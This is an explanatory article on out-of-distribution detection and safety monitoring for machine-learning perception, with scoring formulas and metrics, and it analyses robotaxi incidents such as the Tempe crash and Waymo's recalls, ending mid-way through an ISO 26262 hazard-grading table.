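# Out-of-distribution detection in cars, aircraft, medical devices and robots: consequences, certification and monitoring

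## What out-of-distribution detection is and how safety engineers use it

Out-of-distribution detection is a family of methods for detecting when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike the data it learned from. Such models return an answer to any input, often with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. In a car, an aircraft, a medical device or a robot, other components act on the model's answers, and engineers want a warning before those components act on an answer like this.

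Suppose a car's camera captures a stop sign half hidden by fog. The frame goes to the model, a neural network that returns a label and a confidence, and the model labels the sign "speed limit 30". A second component, the monitor, runs alongside the model and decides whether the rest of the car can trust this input or this output. It computes a score for the frame and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The software that plans the car's path then switches to its fallback, which might mean slowing down, stopping or handing over to a person. Without the alarm, the car would have driven through the junction. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same case in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* to show that errors differ in severity, since reading a 30 sign as a 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30.

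### Unfamiliar, out of bounds or wrong

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the model's training data in appearance or content. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as weather, place, speed or altitude, for which engineers design a system or component. An out-of-model-scope input is one on which the model is wrong, whether or not the input resembles the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced this last term and defined a model's scope as every input x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. Scope is specific to one trained network, so retraining will probably change it.

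An input can fall on the wrong side of one boundary but the right side of another. The first row of the table comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review by researchers at the University of York. The other rows are invented cases for the same sign reader.

| Frame | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model right? |
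|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign, seen by a car built for European roads | No | No | No |
| A stop sign in light fog, which the ODD permits but the training set lacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| A clean, ordinary 30 sign that the model reads as 80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stop sign at night, where the ODD allows only daylight but the training set includes night pictures | No | Yes | Yes |

The problem is in the two middle rows, where a flawless OOD detector would reject the foggy stop sign, which the model read correctly, and accept the plain 30 sign, which the model misread.

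Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a model's errors a perfect OOD detector would stop. They took three standard image collections as training data and paired each with nine sets of OOD images, which contained unknown objects, degraded pictures or pictures deliberately altered to fool a network. They ran two network designs on every pairing and simulated the perfect detector using their knowledge of where each image came from. When the OOD images showed only unknown objects, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%, so in most of those runs more than 7% got through, all of them on familiar kinds of images. The detector stopped a smaller share with degraded and altered pictures, because the model still gets many of those right and errors on familiar images therefore make up more of the total. That share would be larger still on a real road, where strange frames are presumably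 rarer than in these tests.

The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also partly a choice. The same team brightened the test images of one dataset in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These results don't determine the step at which an image becomes OOD.

Designers usually collect training data to represent the ODD, but some of the data may fall outside it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked synthetic runway images against the range of landing positions and angles they wanted their detector to handle. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images fell within that range, and the team discarded the rest before training.

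### Appearance, content and drift

Fog, blur and glare change how a scene looks but not its correct label. Researchers call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for input x, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list causes including a camera that has begun to blur, rain heavier than the designers anticipated, and one piece of software working in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit.

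Semantic shift, or a change of content, occurs when a scene contains something the model was not trained to recognize, such as a sign from another country or an unknown object on the road. The York review distinguishes two forms. In label shift, new classes appear, so p(y) changes. In concept shift, the meaning of a label changes, so p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. If a road authority gave an old sign a new meaning, for example, the frames would look the same as before, so no score computed from a frame could reveal the change.

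The two kinds of change may call for different fallbacks. A blurred stop sign still belongs to a class the model knows, so the system can wait for the next frame, which may be sharp enough to read. Waiting doesn't help when the model has no class for the sign.

Both kinds can arrive in a single odd input or as drift, a gradual change in the inputs a deployed model receives, which shows across many inputs and not in any one of them. Suppose a tenth of the training frames show dusk, and in November a third of the frames from the road do. No single frame is unusual, yet the model now spends far more of its time on the pictures it knows least well. To catch this, a monitor has to compare batches. One common test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, takes some measured quantity s, such as brightness, and finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

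D = maxₛ |F(s) − G(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of training inputs with a value up to s, and G(s) is the same share among recent inputs. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to work on both time scales. Their examples are a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot's monitor should detect at once, and the growth of crops around a farm robot, which takes weeks to show.

### Four ways to score an input

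In the formulas that follow, a higher score means a stranger input. Some of the original papers use the opposite sign.

The cheapest method never touches the model. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. During development they compute each property for every training image and fit a beta distribution to the results, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. From the curve they read off a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit hⱼ that exclude the most extreme values, for instance the outermost 1%. In operation the rule is:

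alarm if sⱼ(x) < lⱼ or sⱼ(x) > hⱼ for any property j

An engineer can explain each of these alarms in a word or two, such as "too bright". But the checks don't consider what the image shows, so a cow in good light passes all four. The false alarms also add up. If each check rejects 2% of ordinary images, the four together can reject up to 8%.

A classifier's own output supplies another score. Just before its answer, the network produces one raw number per class, the logit fᵢ(x), and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

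pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The score is 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x), one minus the probability of the winning class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. They found that the winning probability alone is a poor measure of confidence, as the noise test shows. But they also found that it tends to be lower for errors and OOD inputs than for correct answers, and a detector needs only that difference.

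Softmax has a built-in blind spot, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 10, 1 and 0 give the winner a probability of 0.9998, and so do logits of 5, −4 and −5, although the network responded much more weakly the second time. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the lost information by using a quantity they call energy:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

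With the constant T set to 1, the two sets of logits have energies of about −10 and −5, so the second input stands out. In a real example from the paper, a network trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for one of those photographs and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Other methods look further inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argue that strange inputs stand out better in a network's internal features than in its output, because training fits the output so tightly to the known labels. Their method runs every training image through the network and records z, the list of numbers in a late layer. It then computes the average μᵢ of those lists for each class i, and one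 covariance matrix S for all classes together, which captures how widely the features spread and how they vary with one another. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

The factor S⁻¹ scales distance by the normal spread. With a single feature, a gap of 3 counts as 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but as 1 if the standard deviation is 3.

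This score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on a network's features and rejected it. Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales every feature list to length one, u = z/‖z‖, measures the distance from the new input to every stored training example, sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest:

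r(x) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

They used k = 50 for a training set of 50,000 pictures. The monitor has to store the training features and search them for every input, though modern software searches even very large collections in milliseconds.

The last method rebuilds the input. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from the code. After training on ordinary images only, it reconstructs ordinary images well and strange ones badly. The score is the mean squared difference over the d pixels, where x̂ is the reconstruction:

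R(x) = (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

According to Hodge and colleagues, the autoencoder's reconstruction error detects unusual inputs less accurately near the edge of the training distribution, and adding a Mahalanobis distance computed on the autoencoder's code improves detection. A high error is evidence that a picture is unusual, but it isn't direct evidence that the classifier misread the picture, because the autoencoder is a separate network.

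For that reason, Dario and colleagues would reserve the name "OOD monitor" for scores that use the input alone. An alarm based on the model's features or outputs could mean a strange input or an ordinary one that the model mishandled, and an investigator cannot tell which. The narrower usage makes alarms easier to diagnose, but most of the literature uses "OOD detection" for both kinds of score.

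### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, engineers pick a threshold λ and reject every input that scores above it. They usually pick λ without using any out-of-distribution inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for the nearest-neighbour score. Engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, score n reference inputs, sort the scores from low to high, and set λ to the score at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 reference images and α = 0.05, λ is the 950th score.

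This is convenient because nobody can collect examples of every surprise in advance. But it controls only the rate of false alarms, not how many strange inputs will score below λ, and the chosen α holds only while ordinary inputs resemble the reference set. Even with an α of 0.05, a camera that takes 30 frames a second would set off an average of 1.5 false alarms every second on a normal road. The right α depends on the consequences of false alarms and of missed strange inputs.

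Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of inputs that should raise an alarm and do. The false positive rate is the share of inputs that should not raise an alarm but do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random input that should raise an alarm scores higher than a random input that should not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it is a poor guide to a deployed monitor, which runs at one particular threshold.

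Researchers often swap the labels and count acceptance as the positive result. Their standard metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. Sun and colleagues report it for networks trained on the same small photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives results for three of their five OOD datasets and the average over all five.

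| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (LSUN) | Places (Places365) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 59.7% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 10.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 67.7% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0% | 18.5% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

The spread across test sets matters more than the averages. A team that tested only on house numbers would reasonably have chosen the Mahalanobis distance, and then missed five out of six pictures of places. Even the method with the best overall result misses more than a quarter of the OOD inputs on average. The network's training also makes a large difference. With a training method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the nearest-neighbour average fell to 11.1%.

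### Counting errors caught, errors missed and good outputs lost

All of these figures describe how well a monitor recognises strange inputs. Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures of its effect on safety. In the simplest version, for n inputs:

safety gain = errors that the monitor rejected / n

residual hazard = errors that the monitor accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs that the monitor rejected / n

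Take ten frames from the sign reader, with an alarm for any score above 0.5.

| Frame | Score | Like the training data? | Model right? | Alarm? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foreign sign | 0.9 | No | No | Yes | Safety gain |
| 2. Badly blurred stop sign | 0.7 | No | No | Yes | Safety gain |
| 3. Stop sign in light fog | 0.6 | No | Yes | Yes | Availability cost |
| 4. Ordinary sign | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No | – |
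| 5. Ordinary sign, misread | 0.3 | Yes | No | No | Residual hazard |
| 6–10. Ordinary signs | 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | Yes | Yes | No | – |

This monitor is a perfect OOD detector, rejecting all three unfamiliar frames and accepting all seven familiar ones, so its AUROC is 100%. It is only fair as a safety device, with a safety gain of 0.2, a residual hazard of 0.1 and an availability cost of 0.1. It rejects two of the model's three errors (the true positive rate) and one of its seven correct outputs (the false positive rate). The error has the higher score in 19 of the 21 possible pairs of an error and a correct output, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 90%.

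Lowering the threshold to 0.28 catches frame 5 and leaves no residual hazard. It also rejects frame 4, which doubles the availability cost to 0.2. Safety gain and residual hazard still sum to 0.3, the model's error rate. A monitor can move errors from residual hazard to safety gain, but only a better model can reduce the total.

Counting frames can still make a monitor look better than it is, because the harm depends on what the whole machine does next. In their general form, the three measures compare what happens afterwards with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues evaluated a monitor both ways in a driving simulator. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars under image faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor watched for low contrast and for objects that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next, and any alarm stopped the car. Frame by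 frame it did well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When accidents were counted instead, about 15% of the runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor. It prevented half of those collisions, but the car lost 80% of its availability.

Much of that loss comes from a simplification: an alarm ended the run, so the simulated car never set off again, whereas a real car could restart. The gap between the two ways of counting is still a good reason to be cautious about frame-level results. In some systems a false alarm is itself dangerous. The same paper tests a drone that must make an emergency landing. If a false alarm makes it reject a good spot, only bad ones may be left, so the safety gain can be negative.

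Other teams have since adopted the measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, applies them to a monitor for a car's perception system. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) likewise recommends evaluating a monitor within the system it serves. Engineers can do this in a simulator by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

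### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

Safety engineers in every sector follow much the same routine. They begin with hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction without stopping. They grade each hazard, typically by the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the grade determines how rigorously they must build and test the relevant safety function. Each sector has its own scale of these integrity levels. Work on harm caused by malfunctions in electrical, electronic or programmable systems is called functional safety. Engineers use the hazards to set requirements for the whole system, then use those to set requirements for each component. For example, "The car shall stop at stop signs" might become a limit on the share of stop signs the model misses at a given distance anywhere in the ODD. Hodge and colleagues want the monitor's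 requirements to be just as concrete, with a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate instead of just "a robust OOD detector".

The engineers then collect the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes the usual form, in which evidence supports smaller claims and those support a top claim. For a machine-learning component, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) supplies a template whose top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. For the sign reader, the smaller claims might be that the training data cover the ODD, that independent tests found few enough missed signs, and that the monitor catches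 a stated share of the remaining errors early enough for the fallback to work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a worked case for the model in a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Such an argument holds only in the environment it names, so someone or something has to notice when the car has left it.

### Where a monitor can serve

Monitors use out-of-distribution scores in operation, but engineers can also use them much earlier. Hodge and colleagues sort the methods by stage of development, starting with the choice of data. At that stage, a score can pick out training images that do not belong, help find wrong labels, and reveal parts of the operational design domain that the data barely cover. The monitor's own training data also need checking. Guérin and colleagues noticed that one of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained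 on. A monitor fitted to all 50,000 learns to treat those failures as normal. Leaving out such images takes almost no effort, and it slightly raised the average share of errors that one simple monitor caught, from 75% to 77%, with average precision unchanged at 68%.

In testing, engineers use the scores to find regions where the model does not meet its requirements. They can then gather more data for those regions or shrink the ODD. They can also make the detector's performance a condition of release. Good detector scores do not show that the system is safe. Hodge and colleagues note that some authors treat "in distribution" as a synonym for "safe" and judge safety by a detector's recall or accuracy. But a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1%, and many unfamiliar inputs are harmless.

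Several monitors can run in series during operation. Dario and colleagues first check the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, then check the image statistics, run the model, and check the model's internal features. In their runway experiment, each added monitor caught more errors but also rejected more good outputs. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system must have a fallback it can reach in time or a person who is ready to take over, so designers have to plan for the monitor when they lay out the system. Robots with a learned policy, a model that turns sensor readings directly into actions, are harder to monitor because a single reading may look normal while the sequence of readings and actions has gone wrong.

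After deployment, engineers use logged alarms to find what the training set lacked, and drift tests to check whether operating conditions still match it. Either finding can lead them to collect new data, retrain the model and revise the ODD, and they then have to update the safety case and retest the monitor. Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures hold only for the model and operating domain on which they were computed, so a safety gain measured with the old model is not evidence about the new one.

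## Robotaxis in unfamiliar road situations

In the United States, accident reports and recall filings record what self-driving cars did in situations their software handled badly. These documents usually show where the car went and what harm followed, but they are less clear on whether the input was unlike the training data, outside the operational design domain (ODD), or familiar and mishandled. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer the answer from the car's behaviour and the fix.

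### The 2018 death in Tempe

The fullest record comes from early testing on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide avenue 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A test operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency but was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

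The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent movement and the usual goal of objects with that label.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | – |
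| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around |
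| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path, largely because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. Her successive positions ran steadily from left to right across the road, but after each change of label the software had only a single position to work from and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software treated her as travelling along the lane like ordinary traffic.

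The software also didn't properly account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, because it assigned pedestrians a goal only near one. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, as long as it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. This gap can't be the whole explanation, since the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company told investigators that it had worried about false alarms causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car covered almost 20 metres in that second. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s², and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

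The changing labels could have served as a warning. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, based on its recorded speeds. Stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres within the system's own limits on braking and on how quickly braking could build up. A monitor that braked for objects with unstable labels could therefore have stopped the car in time without an OOD score. It would also have braked for many harmless objects, and Uber was already holding back braking because it feared false alarms.

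Based on the NTSB's account, the car appears to have been within its ODD. It was on a mapped test route, on a dry road, at a permitted speed, and Uber allowed testing at night. It is less clear whether Herzberg was unlike the training data. The data may have included few examples of someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, though pedestrians were not rare on that stretch. The city later counted 66 there in a day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The software reported no sensor or system failure, so this was the kind of hazard covered by the standard ISO 21448, which addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction.

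The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. It also criticized Uber for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, which left the operator as almost the only fallback. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

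### Work zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so no operator can brake. When Waymo decides that its software has a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It normally fixes the defect by sending an update to its own cars.

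| Recall | Vehicles | Known events | Collisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | None | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | None | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries | None | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | At least 1 | 1 | Software update, complete by 6 November 2026 |

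Press counts for the November recalls differ. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, the number in the June filing and in NHTSA's acknowledgment letter (NHTSA, 2026). The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a larger figure that covers both the fifth and sixth generations.

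Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp around Phoenix and into work zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active road works. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to issue a recall. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries.

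Waymo said the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the work zone. Which cause applied matters for monitor design. An alarm about an unusual scene might have helped if the software missed the cones, but a perception monitor had no error to catch if the software recognized them and ranked another hazard higher. The Phoenix events look like failures of recognition, since Waymo reported that the cars did not recognize the closures. The public record does not establish the cause of the Bay Area events, and neither does the software update, which both improved recognition and changed the order of priorities.

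TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes work zones as a daily feature of American freeways, so it is hard to argue that they were novel in themselves. However, a particular layout of cones, signs and merging lanes may have been unlike anything in the training data.

Waymo's ODD is also unclear. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the state's utilities commission, but Waymo did not state in its June recall filing whether the ODD includes active work zones. A sensible reading is that the open lanes beside the works are inside the ODD and the closed lane is outside. If so, a car leaves its ODD as soon as it passes between two cones into the closed lane, and checking its position against the map will not detect the change unless somebody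 has added the closure to the map.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with the new software, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers counts eight entries between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. The official description that Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, suggests a recognition failure more strongly than the June wording did, but it doesn't establish whether the scenes were unusual or the software misread ordinary ones.

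According to Rivers, a day after those three entries a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars drive slowly to hold back all the traffic behind them. The car moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. This event was arguably more novel, because few drivers meet such a roadblock in a normal year, but every object in the scene was familiar. A patrol car in slow traffic looks much the same whether or not its driver is deliberately holding traffic back, so an out-of-distribution score based on the appearance of single frames would probably have stayed low.

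California's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The agency's spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed the two November recalls on the 19th, and by the end of the month it still had no permanent fix for cars entering closed lanes.

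### School buses and police officers

School buses are a good test of how far OOD detection could help, because they are large, common and painted to attract attention. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for the buses, but some then drove on too soon.

Waymo gave the reason in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With this release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. Waymo identified the first such event on 22 September, about a week after widely deploying the release.

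This was a familiar input that the software mishandled. The car had already responded correctly to the bus, so a flawless OOD detector would not have rejected the image. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the fault, which appeared only when engineers changed a different part of the software. A check on the car's planned action, such as a rule against setting off while a stop arm is out, could have caught the error, but only if the car continued to detect the arm.

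Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether it had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), nearly 3,000 cars are under investigation, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

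The update may have failed to remove the fault, or it may have worked and the later violations may have other causes. Waymo's filing lends some support to the second explanation. Its engineers found the fault while studying an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses, which implies that some cars were passing them before the increase. Outsiders can't classify the later violations until NHTSA publishes its findings.

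The recall over hand signals also involves a car that responded correctly at first. According to Claims Journal, the car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The article mentions no injuries. The car had apparently understood the officer until it lost sight of them, so the cause may not have been an unfamiliar gesture, although hand signals vary widely and some could easily be unlike the training data. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the system discarded its earlier observations. Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm this.

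A Waymo car struck a child on foot near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. It is not yet publicly known whether the software misjudged the child or had too little time to react.

### Why stopping is an imperfect fallback

On a quiet street, a car that cannot trust its perception can usually slow down and stop at little risk. On a freeway, stopping creates a hazard for everyone behind. A driver who comes upon a stationary car needs a distance of

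d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop, where v is the driver's speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², this is about 26 metres at 25 mph and 104 metres at 65 mph. A bend or a lorry can easily hide a stopped car until a driver is closer than that. The shoulder is a better place to stop, but road works often take it away.

The position of the car when the alarm comes also matters. If the alarm comes before the car reaches the cones, it can stay in the open lane without stopping. If the alarm comes after the car has passed between them, stopping leaves it among workers and machinery, but driving on at speed is worse. Waymo's June remedy was a compromise in which a car slows down when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and remote staff are more available to help. At 65 mph a car travels 290 metres in ten seconds, so it has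 to slow down before a remote helper can be of much use.

Slowing down can be the wrong response too. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 cars because, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes the event behind the recall, in which an empty car detected the water on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed. A better detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. The right fallback depends on the hazard, and an alarm that only flags unusual input doesn't identify it.

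Waymo can also keep its cars away from situations they handle badly. After the flood event, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. To avoid closed lanes, it has stopped using freeways altogether. This is the most dependable fallback, but it greatly reduces availability because Waymo also loses all the freeway trips its cars would have completed without trouble.

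### How one fault reaches a whole fleet

In the school-bus and work-zone filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, since every car runs the same software. A mechanical fault such as a worn brake might affect only a few cars in a production run. The fleet has also grown quickly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 1,212 vehicles in a May 2025 recall, compared with 4,488 in a November 2026 recall. The comparison is rough because the recalls did not all cover the same part of the fleet, but a faulty release can now reach several times as many cars.

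Shared software also makes errors cluster. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a confusing lane closure and each has an independent 1% chance of entering it. On average one driver will, and the chance that seven or more do is below one in ten thousand. Cars with identical software may also average one error per 100 passes over many closures, but if 100 of them pass the same closure and see nearly the same scene, almost all of them could enter it. Real cars fall between these cases because light, traffic and viewing angle vary. Still, five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day and all seven Bay Area entries on another.

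TNW reports Waymo's claim that its cars reduced crashes causing serious injury or worse 13-fold, compared with human drivers, over more than 170 million autonomous miles. Thirteen work-zone entries without a collision are consistent with that record. But a low average crash rate is weak evidence about the risk on a day when many cars meet the same unfamiliar closure and workers are standing behind the cones.

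Central control also speeds up repairs. Waymo installed the school-bus update on every affected car in 12 days and the work-zone update in about two weeks. But an onboard monitor is usually part of the software that all the cars share, so if it wrongly accepts a scene in one car, it will probably do the same in the others.

Comparing events across cars offers some protection from this. Waymo's safety committee met quickly, the day after the seven Bay Area entries, but that was too late to prevent any of them. If several of those cars entered the same closure, an automatic warning from the first could have kept the rest out.

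## What car safety standards and approval rules require

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, its software had reported no sensor or system failure. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so it barely covered a crash of this kind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published two documents about cars whose software misjudges the road even though every part works. None of the three is law by itself. Manufacturers follow them largely because customers write them into contracts and courts can treat them as evidence of good practice.

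### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and updated with a second edition in 2018, covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to maintenance. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction, combine each with a driving situation, and rate the resulting event on three scales.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Survival uncertain, or death | – |
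| Exposure (E) | Very rare situation | Under 1% of driving time | 1% to 10% | Over 10% |
| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm | 90% to 99% can | Fewer than 90% can | – |

The ratings yield an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the mildest, to D, the strictest. The standard prints a lookup table for this, but the table amounts to a sum:

S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D

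Below 7, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

Automatic emergency braking can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking when nothing is there, known as "ghost braking". Borg and colleagues analysed both hazards for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian-braking system. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as severe and almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The first two rows below convert these ratings to ISO's numbers. The exposure ratings and the third row are illustrative.

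| Event | S | E | C | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver misses a pedestrian on a country road | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | ASIL A |
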